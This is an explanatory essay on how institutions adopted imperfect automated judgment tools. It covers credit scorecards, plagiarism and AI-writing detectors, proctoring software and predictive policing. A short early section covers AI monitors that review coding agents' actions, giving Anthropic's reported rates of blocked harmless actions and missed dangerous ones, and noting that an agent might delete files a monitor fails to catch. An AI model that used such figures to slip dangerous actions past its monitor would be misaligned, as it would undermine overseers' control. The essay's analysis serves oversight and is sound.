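# How institutions adopted imperfect automated judgment tools, and what followed

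## What automated judgment tools do and how their errors add up

An automated judgment tool is software that scores or flags people or things they have done, so that an institution can act on the result. Large American stores and finance companies began using such tools in the late 1950s to decide who should get credit. Universities now run them on student essays and on video of students sitting exams at home, and police forces have used them to decide where to send patrols. These institutions knew the software would make mistakes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), some of the best-rated borrowers default and some of the worst-rated repay in full. Every other tool of this kind also errs in both directions.

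AI companies have recently started using AI systems to check the conduct of other AI systems, and these checkers also make mistakes. The older tools have been through years of audits, complaints and cancelled contracts, which offer some evidence of what tends to happen when institutions rely on error-prone tools.

Software can fit the definition even if a person makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers federal departments, a score counts if an officer looks at it before deciding, because it assists the officer's judgment. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that minimum age doesn't count, since applying the rule takes no judgment.

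### What goes in and what comes out

A credit-scoring model uses a person's borrowing record, including whether they paid on time, how much they owe, and how long their accounts have been open. A typical model uses eight to fifteen such characteristics. It assigns points for each one according to its value, and the score is the total. On the most common scale, Fair Isaac's, scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. Lenders act on the score, sometimes through a loan officer and sometimes automatically. The Federal Reserve found that each lender sets its own cutoff. An applicant who scores below it can be refused the loan or charged a higher rate.

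Universities run two kinds of software on essays. A text-matching checker compares a paper with stored sources, such as web pages and earlier student papers, and reports how much of the text also appears in them. The instructor can open the sources and compare. An AI-writing detector estimates from the wording alone whether an AI system wrote the text, so the instructor has no source to compare. Turnitin's detector gives the instructor a percentage and a copy of the essay with the suspect passages highlighted, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. The instructor then decides what to do, and the student can lose the mark or face a misconduct charge.

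Exam-proctoring software analyses a recording of the student during the exam. One such product, Proctorio, combines the video frames it classed as suspicious and any abnormal behaviour into a percentage called the "suspicion level", and lists the class from most to least suspicious, according to Cal State Fullerton's guidance for instructors. Each flag has a time stamp so that an instructor can go to that moment in the video. Ordinary movement can trigger a flag, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)*. Proctorio says on its blog that its software makes no decisions about cheating and that the suspicion level is one data point for the institution to interpret. The student's exam result is still at stake, and perhaps their place on the course.

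*Predictive policing* (Perry, 2013), a guide from the research organisation RAND, defines predictive policing as the use of statistical techniques to pick targets for police intervention. The forecasts are based mostly on records of past crime, though some models add facts about an area, such as its economic conditions or how many people on parole live there. CNA (2020), another American research organisation, separates place-based tools, which forecast where crime will happen, from person-based tools, which forecast who will be involved in it. Commanders and officers act on the forecasts, so people in a flagged area or on a list can come under police attention for something that hasn't happened. CNA warns that the forecasts can also reproduce the biases of past policing because they rely on past records.

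An AI monitor is an AI system that examines another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks misconduct. Anthropic built one for its programming agent, Claude Code, and has since made it the default on several paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that before the agent takes an action that could do real damage, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, and allows or blocks the action. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews finished sessions, including the agent's reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Because these monitors judge programs, their mistakes harm the people around the agent, such as a user whose harmless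 command is blocked, or a company whose files the agent deletes because the monitor missed the danger.

### Two ways to be wrong

Most of these tools produce a score, which has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold. Cases that score above the threshold get a flag, and the institution treats them as suspicious or refuses them. The exception is credit scores, where cases below the threshold get the flag.

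*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers what a detector's score of "98% AI-generated" could mean. It could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw model output rescaled to resemble a probability. Readers can't tell which from the number alone, but the percentage sign makes it easy to mistake the score for the probability of guilt.

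Two rates describe a tool's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or harmless cases that the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of guilty or harmful cases that it misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more of the guilty but also flags more of the innocent. Raising it does the reverse, so reducing both rates requires a more accurate tool.

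In July 2024, Turnitin began showing an asterisk in place of AI scores under 20% and stopped highlighting text in those essays. It did this to avoid false positives, but an essay with a little AI writing in it can now get through with none of that writing marked.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measures false positives from GPTZero, a commercial detector that labels essays "AI", "mixed" or "human" and attaches a level of confidence. On essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, the "AI" label produced very few false positives. Counting "mixed" essays as well, and accepting lower confidence, raised the false positive rate about tenfold. The age of the essays matters because nobody can be sure that the writer of a recent text didn't use AI. For the same reason, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) gives false positive rates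 only for research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and a "flag rate" for those from 2023 to 2025.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show the same trade-off, although the company added a second check rather than moving a threshold. The first check, a quick one with instructions to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check on the actions the first had flagged cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real examples. Whether the second check was worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the error rates don't measure.

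### Why a 1% error rate can mean mostly wrong flags

An instructor wants to know how likely a flagged student is to be guilty. That probability is the tool's precision, the share of flagged cases that it flagged correctly. An instructor can't get it from either error rate alone, because it depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common the conduct is among all the cases examined.

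In an invented example, a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays, of which 500 are AI-written. The tool catches 80% of those, so it flags 400 correctly and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written essays. Of the 495 flags, 400 are correct, a precision of about 81%. At a false positive rate of 4%, the wrong flags rise to 380 and precision drops to about 51%, so nearly half of the flagged essays are human-written.

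If the false positive rate is again 1% but only 10 of the 10,000 essays are AI-written, the tool finds 8 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest essays, so precision falls to about 7%.

| AI-written essays in 10,000 (invented) | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 95 | about 81% |
| 500 | 4% | 400 | 380 | about 51% |
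| 10 | 1% | 8 | about 100 | about 7% |

The tool in the last row is the same as the tool in the first. A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of the accused are innocent: in the first row 19% of them are, and in the last row 93%. One line of arithmetic covers all three cases:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (guilty cases ÷ innocent cases) × (share of guilty caught ÷ false positive rate)

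A vendor can improve the second bracket, but the first depends on whom the institution chooses to test. With 500 AI-written essays, the tool makes a little over 4 correct flags for each wrong one. With 10, it makes about 1 correct flag for every 12 wrong ones.

The error rates in the example are similar to those vendors report. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* puts Turnitin's false positive rate at under 1% for whole documents in which the tool finds at least 20% AI writing, and about 4% for single sentences. Low precision also occurs in practice. Instructors who use Respondus Monitor, another proctoring product, should expect more false flags than true ones, according to *Respondus Monitor*, a help page from UCA, an American university.

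The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of using lie detectors to screen government employees for spies, applies the same arithmetic as the case of 10 guilty in 10,000. The arithmetic holds even though a polygraph isn't an automated judgment tool in the present sense. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it thought any polygraph would be in the field. A threshold that catches 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. If failing requires stronger signs of deception, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee called the choice between these thresholds unacceptable. It advised agencies that used polygraphs anyway to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against the employee.

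If the same test is given to a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty. Accuracy, threshold and base rate all affect the number of wrong flags per correct one, and the National Research Council found the base rate to be by far the most important. It's also the one institutions know least about. The committee noted that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening, though one can put rough bounds on it. A university buys a detector partly because it can't tell how many students use AI, but it needs that number to know how far to trust a flag.

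A tool with low precision can still be useful to the institution that runs it. About 40% of new accounts given to people with Fair Isaac scores below 520 ended in serious delinquency or worse, compared with under 1% for people at 760 or above. If those accounts are typical, about three in five of the people turned away by a lender that refuses everyone below 520 would have paid. The lender may still make more money by refusing them all, because one default can cost more than several good loans earn. Wrong refusals harm the applicants, while the lender loses money on defaults, so they disagree about where the threshold belongs.

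An overall false positive rate also hides which students are wrongly flagged. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows that better engineering can't fully fix these uneven errors in detectors that work from a single text. Some students may naturally write much as an AI system does. For any test, the share of AI text it flags can exceed the share of these students' honest essays it flags by at most some amount, δ. A detector that catches a share β of AI text must therefore flag at least β − δ of their honest essays. If these students make up a share π of all students, the overall false positive rate is at least π × (β − δ). With π at 10%, β at 80% and δ at 5 percentage points, that is 7.5%, or 750 wrong flags in 10,000 honest essays.

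Garland picked those values for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write this way. The formula can also give an upper limit on the size of this group. If a detector really does catch 80% of AI text with a false positive rate of 1%, students whose writing is that close to AI output can make up at most about 1.3% of those tested. So a vendor's low false positive rate, if it holds for the university's own students, is evidence that the group is small. The detector would still flag at least three quarters of those students' honest work.

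### The tasks that come with a tool

An institution that adopts one of these tools takes on several jobs, in roughly this order. It has to decide whether the software judges better than its own staff, as lenders did when they replaced loan officers' opinions with scores. It has to check the tool's accuracy on its own cases, a job universities faced with plagiarism checkers and AI-writing detectors. Then somebody has to review the flags, and exam proctoring was a test of whether people do this. The person being judged will want reasons and a way to correct errors, which American borrowers obtained by law, or a hearing, which students accused on the basis of software have had to ask for. The institution also needs to find out whether the tool achieves anything, a question police forces faced with crime prediction. Eventually it must decide whether to keep the tool, and by then dropping it may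 be expensive. Companies that run AI monitors will face the same jobs, except that their tools judge software instead of borrowers or students.

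## How lenders replaced loan officers' judgment with scores

American lenders gradually shifted most of the judging of borrowers from loan officers to scores between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s. They did so partly because scores predicted repayment better, but also because scores were cheap, companies that bought loans wanted them, and lenders accused of discrimination found them easier to defend than a loan officer's opinion.

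### From character to points

In the 1870s and 1880s, American shops sold on credit to more and more strangers. Merchants began to share lists of customers who hadn't paid, and businessmen set up the first consumer credit bureaus to collect and sell information about borrowers. According to *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019), the bureaus' agents asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling. Department stores hired credit managers, who interviewed applicants and watched how they dressed and behaved. The managers cared about character because someone who could repay might still choose not to. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), a manager could reject an applicant for their race, sex, marital status or suspected alcoholism.

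In the 1930s a few companies, most notably the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel, began to give credit applicants points for their occupation, income, marital status, race and neighbourhood. Homeowners got more points than renters, and professionals more than labourers. Anyone whose total passed a threshold got credit. The designers chose the characteristics partly by what they thought showed moral character. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, used loan records to choose them instead. He divided instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies into good and bad, then used discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income and that women were better risks than men, but lenders mostly ignored his work.

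William Fair and Earl Isaac were operations researchers, who applied mathematics to running organisations. They founded their company in California in 1956 with about $2,400. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, writes that they sent letters to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders and got only one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. American Investment had its first scorecards by 1958 and a system for all its 800 offices by 1960. The clerks who used the scorecards had no calculators, so Fair Isaac printed the points on a card. A clerk looked up each of the applicant's answers, wrote down the number next to it and added up the column.

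Kiviat gives two reasons other lenders held back. Credit managers didn't want to give up judging character, which they saw as central to their job. And the records a scorecard needed were on paper, often handwritten.

### How Fair Isaac built a scorecard

Fair Isaac's analysts travelled to a lender's branches, sampled old accounts and photographed the files page by page. Back in California, women working from home at piece rates turned each file into numerical codes, which others punched onto cards for a computer. For every account, the analysts needed to know what information the lender had when the customer applied and how the account later turned out.

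Someone had to decide what "turned out badly" meant. It could mean one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without paying, and lenders' policies differed. An account that looked good at the second snapshot might also go bad a month later. Scoring therefore still relied on judgment, but it moved some of that judgment from loan officers, who assessed one applicant at a time, to analysts, whose choices affected every applicant.

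Bad accounts are usually scarce, and the Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule that a sample should contain at least 1,500 of them. The analyst then looks for answers that are more common among the good accounts than among the bad. Montgomery Ward, a large retailer that had been a Fair Isaac customer since 1960, gave Congress an illustration. If homeowners hold 90% of the good accounts and only 20% of the bad ones, homeownership separates the two groups well. If men hold 60% of both the good and the bad accounts, an applicant's sex is useless as a predictor.

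To see what the homeownership figures are worth, take 900 good accounts and 100 bad ones. Homeowners hold 810 of the good and 20 of the bad, or about 40 good accounts for each bad one. Everyone else holds 90 good and 80 bad, barely more than one for one. The overall odds were 9 to 1, so owning a home multiplies the odds of repayment by 4.5, and not owning one divides them by 8. Other answers multiply the odds by other amounts. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the analyst can turn every multiplier into points that a clerk only has to add:

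log(odds of repayment) = starting value + points for answer 1 + points for answer 2 + …

Simple ratios like these would count some things twice, since homeowners also tend to be older and better paid. Statisticians therefore estimate all the weights together, now usually by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They drop characteristics that add little, then test the scorecard on accounts they had kept out of the sample. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the percentage of bad accounts that fall below it and the percentage of good accounts that do. It ranges from 0, for a scorecard that doesn't separate good accounts from bad at all, to 100, for one that separates them perfectly. A scorecard with only the homeownership question would get 70, because 80% of the bad accounts and 10% of the good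 ones fall below the cut-off.

A custom scorecard cost about $32,000 and worked for one lender and one product. A Dallas banker told Congress he was surprised that his bank's credit-card scorecard couldn't separate good customers from bad ones for another kind of loan. Applicants did not have a single credit score in the modern sense, since the same person could be a good risk at one company and a poor risk at another.

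### Where to draw the line

A scorecard estimates the risk, but the lender's managers still have to decide how much risk to take. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a good loan earns the lender $100 and a bad one loses it $1,000. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, the lender can expect to make

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100 × *p* dollars.

That is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, because it takes the profit from ten good loans to cover the loss from one bad one.

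| Chance of default | Of 1,000 applicants, how many would repay | Result of lending to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | $78,000 profit |
| 5% | 950 | $45,000 profit |
| 9% | 910 | $1,000 profit |
| 15% | 850 | $65,000 loss |
| 40% | 600 | $340,000 loss |

The lender has to apply this test to each group of applicants separately, because a good average can hide a group that loses money. If the lender accepts the first four groups in the table, its overall default rate is under 8% and it makes $59,000. If it refused the fourth group, it would make $124,000. A loan officer who sees only that the branch is profitable can't easily notice this, but a manager can once a scorecard has sorted the accounts. However, 850 of the 1,000 people refused would have repaid.

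The cut-off also depends on how much the lender charges. If it charges enough to earn $200 on a good loan, it can accept anyone whose chance of default is below 1 in 6. The fourth group then brings in $20,000, provided that the higher charge doesn't cause more defaults. In the late 1980s and 1990s lenders increasingly used scores this way, and began charging more to risky borrowers they would once have refused.

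### The people who never got a loan

A lender can count the bad loans it made, but it never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't work out its scorecard's false positive rate, which here is the share of good payers it turns away. It also has to build its next scorecard from the records of people it accepted, so past refusals shape the evidence for future decisions. This feedback loop started before scoring did, because the first scorecards relied on accounts that loan officers had approved.

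*What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) recounts an episode at the lender Household Finance in about 1970, as told by Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project for Fair Isaac. An executive said that a black man was less likely to pay than a white man, all other things being equal. Earl Isaac proposed checking the data, so his team built one set of scorecards with race and one without. The results were the same. Sanderson said that race did predict repayment if one knew nothing else about a customer, but it added almost nothing once the customer's other answers were included.

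Poon points out that the test covered only customers whom Household's staff had already accepted. If the staff had accepted only those black applicants who looked as strong as their better white customers, the two groups would repay equally well, regardless of how the refused applicants would have done. So the test could show that race didn't help rank Household's existing customers, but not whether the company had been turning away black applicants who would have repaid.

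The same problem can make a scorecard too generous. A loan officer might accept renters only if they have excellent references. The renters in the lender's files would then repay as well as the homeowners, and the scorecard would take no points off for renting. If the lender then stopped checking references and accepted every renter with a passing score, defaults would rise.

Statisticians try to correct for this with "reject inference". They estimate how the refused applicants would have repaid and add them to the sample with those estimates. Fair Isaac called its version "augmentation". The estimates have to come from accepted customers who look similar on paper, so they go wrong whenever the loan officer had a good reason for refusing that nobody wrote down. Lenders can find out directly by lending to some people below the cut-off and seeing who repays. In the invented example, lending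 to 1,000 applicants with a 15% chance of default would cost the lender $65,000.

### Congress asks whether scoring is arbitrary

In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had set up to study the industry, endorsed credit scoring. It argued that a lender who refuses good customers loses them to a competitor, and that statistics can show which characteristics predict repayment. Five of the six politicians on the commission dissented from parts of the report. One of them complained that many of the findings were really those of the commission's staff.

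The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status. Congress then held hearings on adding race, religion, age and other characteristics. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who had introduced the law's first version to the House, wanted lenders to judge applicants as individuals, not by the loss statistics of a class of debtors. Many complaints concerned age. One retired man in New Jersey had $50,000 in securities, a yearly income of over $14,000, an apartment he owned outright and no debts except $50 at Texaco. When he answered an invitation to apply for a credit card, the issuer turned him down. Arthur Flemming, who chaired the US Commission on Civil Rights, said lenders should treat older people as individuals even where a study found them slightly riskier.

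Montgomery Ward's credit manager replied that these were complaints about "blackballing", the old practice of refusing everyone in a category. His company's scorecards combined about twelve factors, and no single factor could get an applicant refused. He had a point about loan officers, who, according to the Federal Reserve, often worked through a list of requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an applicant for failing just one. With a score, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Lenders' associations wanted the law to ban only refusals based "solely" on a protected characteristic, which would have left scoring unaffected.

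One factor can decide an application even when the lender scores others too. Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission described a Household scorecard that gave a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a black applicant none. If two applicants gave the same answers to every other question, race alone could put one above the cut-off and the other below it. The company replied that the scorecard came from a short test that it had ended in 1970.

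The two sides used "arbitrary" in different senses. Sullivan and Flemming thought it arbitrary to refuse a person credit because of what other people in the same category had done. Scorecards can't avoid this, because they work by comparing applicants with earlier borrowers. Loan officers can't entirely avoid it either, because their hunches also come from earlier customers. Lenders considered a decision arbitrary if it depended on which loan officer made it. By that definition scoring was clearly fairer, because the same answers always got the same score.

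At a Senate hearing at the end of the decade, a senator asked Bill Fair whether the law should let him use race. Fair said it should, along with religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He argued that leaving out any characteristic that helped to predict repayment would lead to more wrong decisions. If Congress wanted to help women or black applicants, he thought it should say so and set a figure that everyone could check, such as a 1% higher acceptance rate. His testimony was more candid than most, and his proposal would at least have made the policy's drawbacks visible. But he assumed that the records were a fair guide to who would repay, and as Poon notes, a scorecard built on discriminatory decisions will repeat them.

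### Whether the law restrained scoring or legitimised it

Congress largely sided with Sullivan on what lenders could look at. In 1976 it extended the Act to cover race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Lenders couldn't use race, sex or religion even if the statistics supported it, though scoring systems could consider age within limits. The Act also required lenders to give refused applicants their reasons. The Federal Reserve then wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under these rules, a scoring system that considers age must be based on data and be "demonstrably and statistically sound", and it can't use race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status. Kiviat describes this as a bright line between statistically sound methods and everything else.

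The distinction mattered because of how courts were likely to handle discrimination cases. Congress had said it wanted them to use the "effects test" from employment law, which has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a practice hurts a protected group. The lender then responds that the practice is related to creditworthiness. Finally, the applicant can show that another practice would serve the lender as well and do less harm. At the second step, a lender with a scorecard could present default rates as evidence, while a lender that relied on loan officers could offer only their testimony. In 1976 the trade magazine *Banking* told banks with many consumer loans to start scoring, "fast, and well". Its article on the subject, written by a lawyer, added that a badly designed scorecard would also invite lawsuits.

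By restricting what went into a scorecard, the law made scorecards safer to use. Fair Isaac had lost the argument about race and sex, but the law brought it customers. Sanderson told Poon that the Act was "a real benefit" to the company because it pushed lenders who had never accepted scoring to adopt it. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, went further. It said that a bank deciding by score alone may treat two applicants with different scores differently, because they are not in the same situation.

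The fear of lawsuits probably sped up a change that large consumer lenders already had commercial reasons to make. Sanderson's account comes from the firm that profited, and Fair Isaac's own internal history dates the change in lenders' attitudes to about 1972, two years before the Act. Mortgage lenders had been banned from racial and religious discrimination since 1968, but they didn't adopt scoring until the 1990s. By the end of the 1970s most of the biggest banks, finance companies and card issuers were using scores, and Fair told the Senate that scoring played a part in 20% to 30% of decisions on credit applications.

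### One score for every lender

Until the 1980s, a lender needed a long history of its own customers to have a scorecard. That changed when the credit bureaus computerized their records and merged into a few national companies. Fair Isaac began building scorecards from bureau records alone, at first to help banks choose whom to send credit-card offers. Before that, a bank gave the bureau a list of requirements, and the bureau removed anyone who failed one from the mailing list. With scores, the bank could choose how far down the ranking to send offers.

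In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general-purpose score that any lender could buy. Scores of this type predict whether a person will fall seriously behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They leave out income and occupation because credit bureaus don't record them. Small and new lenders could now afford scoring. But Fair Isaac had abandoned a principle it had long defended, that a scorecard is valid only for the lender whose records were used to build it. Lenders that bought the new score were relying on predictions that nobody had tested on their own customers.

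Mortgage lenders still needed persuading. Sally Taylor, then a product manager at Fair Isaac, told Marketplace that she spent many lunches explaining scores to mortgage brokers. In 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders about using the scores. Freddie Mac and its sister company Fannie Mae buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. According to Kiviat, the letter surprised even Fair Isaac, and it made a score of 660 the line between "prime" and "subprime" loans. Marketplace says the new policy required scores for every application, but the Federal Reserve says only that the two companies recommended them.

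A company that buys thousands of mortgages, as Freddie Mac does, can't meet the borrowers, so it wants a measure of risk that means the same thing at every lender. Lenders that hoped to sell loans to Freddie Mac therefore had a reason to use credit scores whether or not the scores were more accurate than their own staff, which later made scores very hard to drop.

### Whether scores predicted better

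Researchers had been comparing formulas with experts since before Fair Isaac existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He made a prediction for each man by counting how many of 21 facts about him were favourable, without weighting them. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude-test score and high-school record. The counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form and an interview, but they did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

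In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that Grove and his colleagues collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. They counted a difference in accuracy only if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two roughly tied in the other 64. In most of the studies the expert had more information than the formula, and an expert's experience made little or no difference.

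*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that meta-analysis, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. This is strong evidence that a formula will rarely do worse than an expert, but weaker evidence that accuracy alone justifies a switch, because the two were about equally accurate in nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper, which would matter to a lender with a million applications.

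Few of these experts were loan officers. The best comparison in lending that the Federal Reserve cites is an experiment at a large credit-card issuer. Scoring approved 15% more applicants than the issuer's staff did, and after two years the default rate was 11% lower. Fair Isaac, which sells scores, estimates that lenders who switch to scoring can usually cut their losses by 20% to 30%, or accept 20% to 30% more applicants at the same loss rate. Lenders have kept most of their results private. The published tests compare scores alone with staff alone, so they don't show how well a lender's staff would do using scores.

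The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress examined whether credit scores work equally well for everyone. Its researchers took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003 and checked the same people's records again in December 2004. They added race, sex and age from Social Security data, which nobody had done before on this scale. They studied two commercial scores and also built their own model, using 19 characteristics chosen from 312.

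In every major demographic group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. On average, black and Hispanic people had lower scores than white and Asian people. Researchers checked whether the scoring model was using credit history as a stand-in for race by rebuilding it with data from a single racial group, where race couldn't explain any of the differences. The scores hardly changed. When they did the same for age, young people's scores fell and older people's rose, a change the researchers traced to the length of a person's credit history.

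But the scores weren't equally accurate for every group. Black borrowers fell behind more often than other people with the same scores, while Asian and married borrowers did so less often. The researchers had no data on wealth, employment or education and couldn't fully explain these gaps. They also didn't compare the scores with loan officers' decisions, so their study is evidence that scores rank risk well, but not that they rank it better than people do.

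Critics of scoring have a stronger case about people with "thin" files, meaning very few credit accounts, because any estimate from a short record is noisy. If someone with twenty accounts pays one of them late, the other nineteen help show whether it was bad luck or a sign of trouble, but someone with two accounts has only one other for comparison. Industry estimates in the Federal Reserve's report put the number of Americans with no file, or one too thin for a reliable score, at 35 to 50 million. They include many young people, recent immigrants and people who have recently divorced or lost a spouse.

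Recent immigrants whose credit files were long enough to score still repaid better than their scores predicted. Their files looked like those of young people, who tend to repay worse, because neither group had had time to build a long credit history in the United States. This error also came from having too little information, but unlike noise, it consistently counted against one group. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent, regular bills and credit histories from abroad to the records.

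Some observers told the Federal Reserve that a loan officer would serve such people better, because an officer can ask about their rent or hear why they missed a payment. Many lenders still look for the reasons behind a low or middling score. Kiviat cites research at banks and credit unions where staff gave weight to applicants' politeness and punctuality, much as the old credit managers did. That may help some people whose scores are misleading. But Sarbin's counsellors had also met the students they were judging, and they did no better than an equation that used two numbers.

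## How universities tested, or failed to test, plagiarism and AI-writing software

A university that trusts bad software may never find out, unlike a lender with a bad scorecard, which finds out within a couple of years because too many borrowers stop paying. If the software flags an honest essay, no later event exposes the mistake, and a student who gets away with cheating won't report it. So the university has to check the vendor's accuracy claim itself, by running the software on papers whose origin it already knows.

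Universities could skip testing plagiarism checkers without doing much harm, because an instructor can check any match by reading the source. Instructors can't check an AI-writing detector's results this way, even though the best-known detector came as an update to a plagiarism checker.

### How plagiarism checkers spread

In 1994 John Barrie, a graduate student at Berkeley, built websites where students on a neurobiology course posted their term papers and reviewed each other's. *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com* (Vie) says Barrie came to believe that 15% to 30% of the 123 students had plagiarised. Some students were also copying papers from the site and handing them in for other courses. *Digital plagiarism* (Barrie and Presti, 2000) describes how they put a password on the site and built an archive of old papers to compare with new ones. Barrie's company opened a commercial version,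 Plagiarism.org, in April 1999 and renamed it Turnitin in 2000.

Universities had several reasons to buy plagiarism-checking software. Websites such as School Sucks, which had received almost 1.6 million visits, gave away term papers. Checking was also cheap. Vie cites an early price for a large institution of $4,000 for 25,000 reports, or 16 cents each. Barrie's main aim was to deter students with a database so big that they wouldn't risk copying. A deterrent can work even if the software misses a lot, as long as students don't know what it misses. Barrie also predicted, in The Irish Times' *Click click, you're caught*, that people would question the credibility of universities that didn't check.

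None of these reasons required anyone to measure the checker's accuracy. Barrie and Presti's own evidence was that, once they started checking, nobody on their course had recycled a paper from an earlier science course. They had no comparison group and were selling the product.

By October 2005 more than 4,000 schools used Turnitin, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2005). Undark (2025) later reported over 16,000 institutions, with 71 million students. Papers submitted by each customer's students were added to Turnitin's archive, which made the product more useful to the next customer and helped the company grow.

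Four high-school students in Virginia and Arizona sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, for keeping copies of their work without permission. According to their complaint, their schools gave a zero to anyone who didn't submit through Turnitin. Three of the students had written on their papers that they didn't agree to the archiving, but Turnitin stored the papers anyway, at the schools' request.

The students lost *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*. Judge Traxler (2009) wrote for a federal appeals court that storing their papers was "fair use", an exception to copyright. The company made money from the papers, but it used them to detect copying, an entirely different purpose from the one the students wrote them for. The ruling protected the archive, which was the company's main advantage over its competitors. Since the suit was about copyright, the court didn't have to consider how well the software worked.

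### How text matching works, and what it misses

Traxler's opinion describes a "fingerprint", a digital code that Turnitin computes from each paper and compares with web pages, journal articles and earlier student papers. A common way to make one is to cut the text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. A mathematical function turns each run into a number, which is always the same for the same five words. The software looks these numbers up in an index of its sources. If many numbers from one passage also occur in a single source, it highlights the passage and links to the source.

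Checking for matching five-word runs can miss copied text that has been reworded. Each word belongs to five runs, so one synonym breaks five matches, and a student who replaces every fifth word leaves no run intact. Real products can still match text after some changes, but not after translation. The method also produces false positives, because a properly quoted sentence matches its source as well as a plagiarized one does.

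*Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most careful tests. The researchers approached 63 companies and tested 15 systems on documents in eight languages. A typical document was one-third copied text, one-third copied text with synonyms substituted, and one-third paraphrase. They scored each system out of 5 on each document, with 3 meaning it had found more than half of the copying and 4 a major portion. On the English documents, PlagScan averaged 4.0, Turnitin 3.7 and the two weakest systems 0.9. No system scored above 2.2 on the Czech documents.

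Turnitin might have done better if the researchers had included subscription journals, which it can search but its competitors can't. Several of the researchers organise conferences that Turnitin and other vendors help pay for, but say this didn't affect the results.

Some systems also marked original writing as suspicious. The test can't measure how often this happens, because most of the documents contained deliberate plagiarism and only one original was required per language. Foltýnek and colleagues found that earlier tests rarely reported false detection rates either. So after twenty years of use, universities knew little about how often the checkers flagged text that wasn't plagiarized. Instructors could at least open the source of a flagged passage and see if it was a quotation.

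### How an AI-writing detector works

An AI-writing detector has to find statistical signs in the wording alone, and there are two main ways to do this.

Some detectors measure how predictable the text is. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads the essay and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The detector then combines the probabilities of all *n* words into a measure called perplexity:

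perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. GPTZero also measures how much the predictability varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026. Some people also write predictably, especially if they have a limited vocabulary, so a detector could mistake their writing for AI text.

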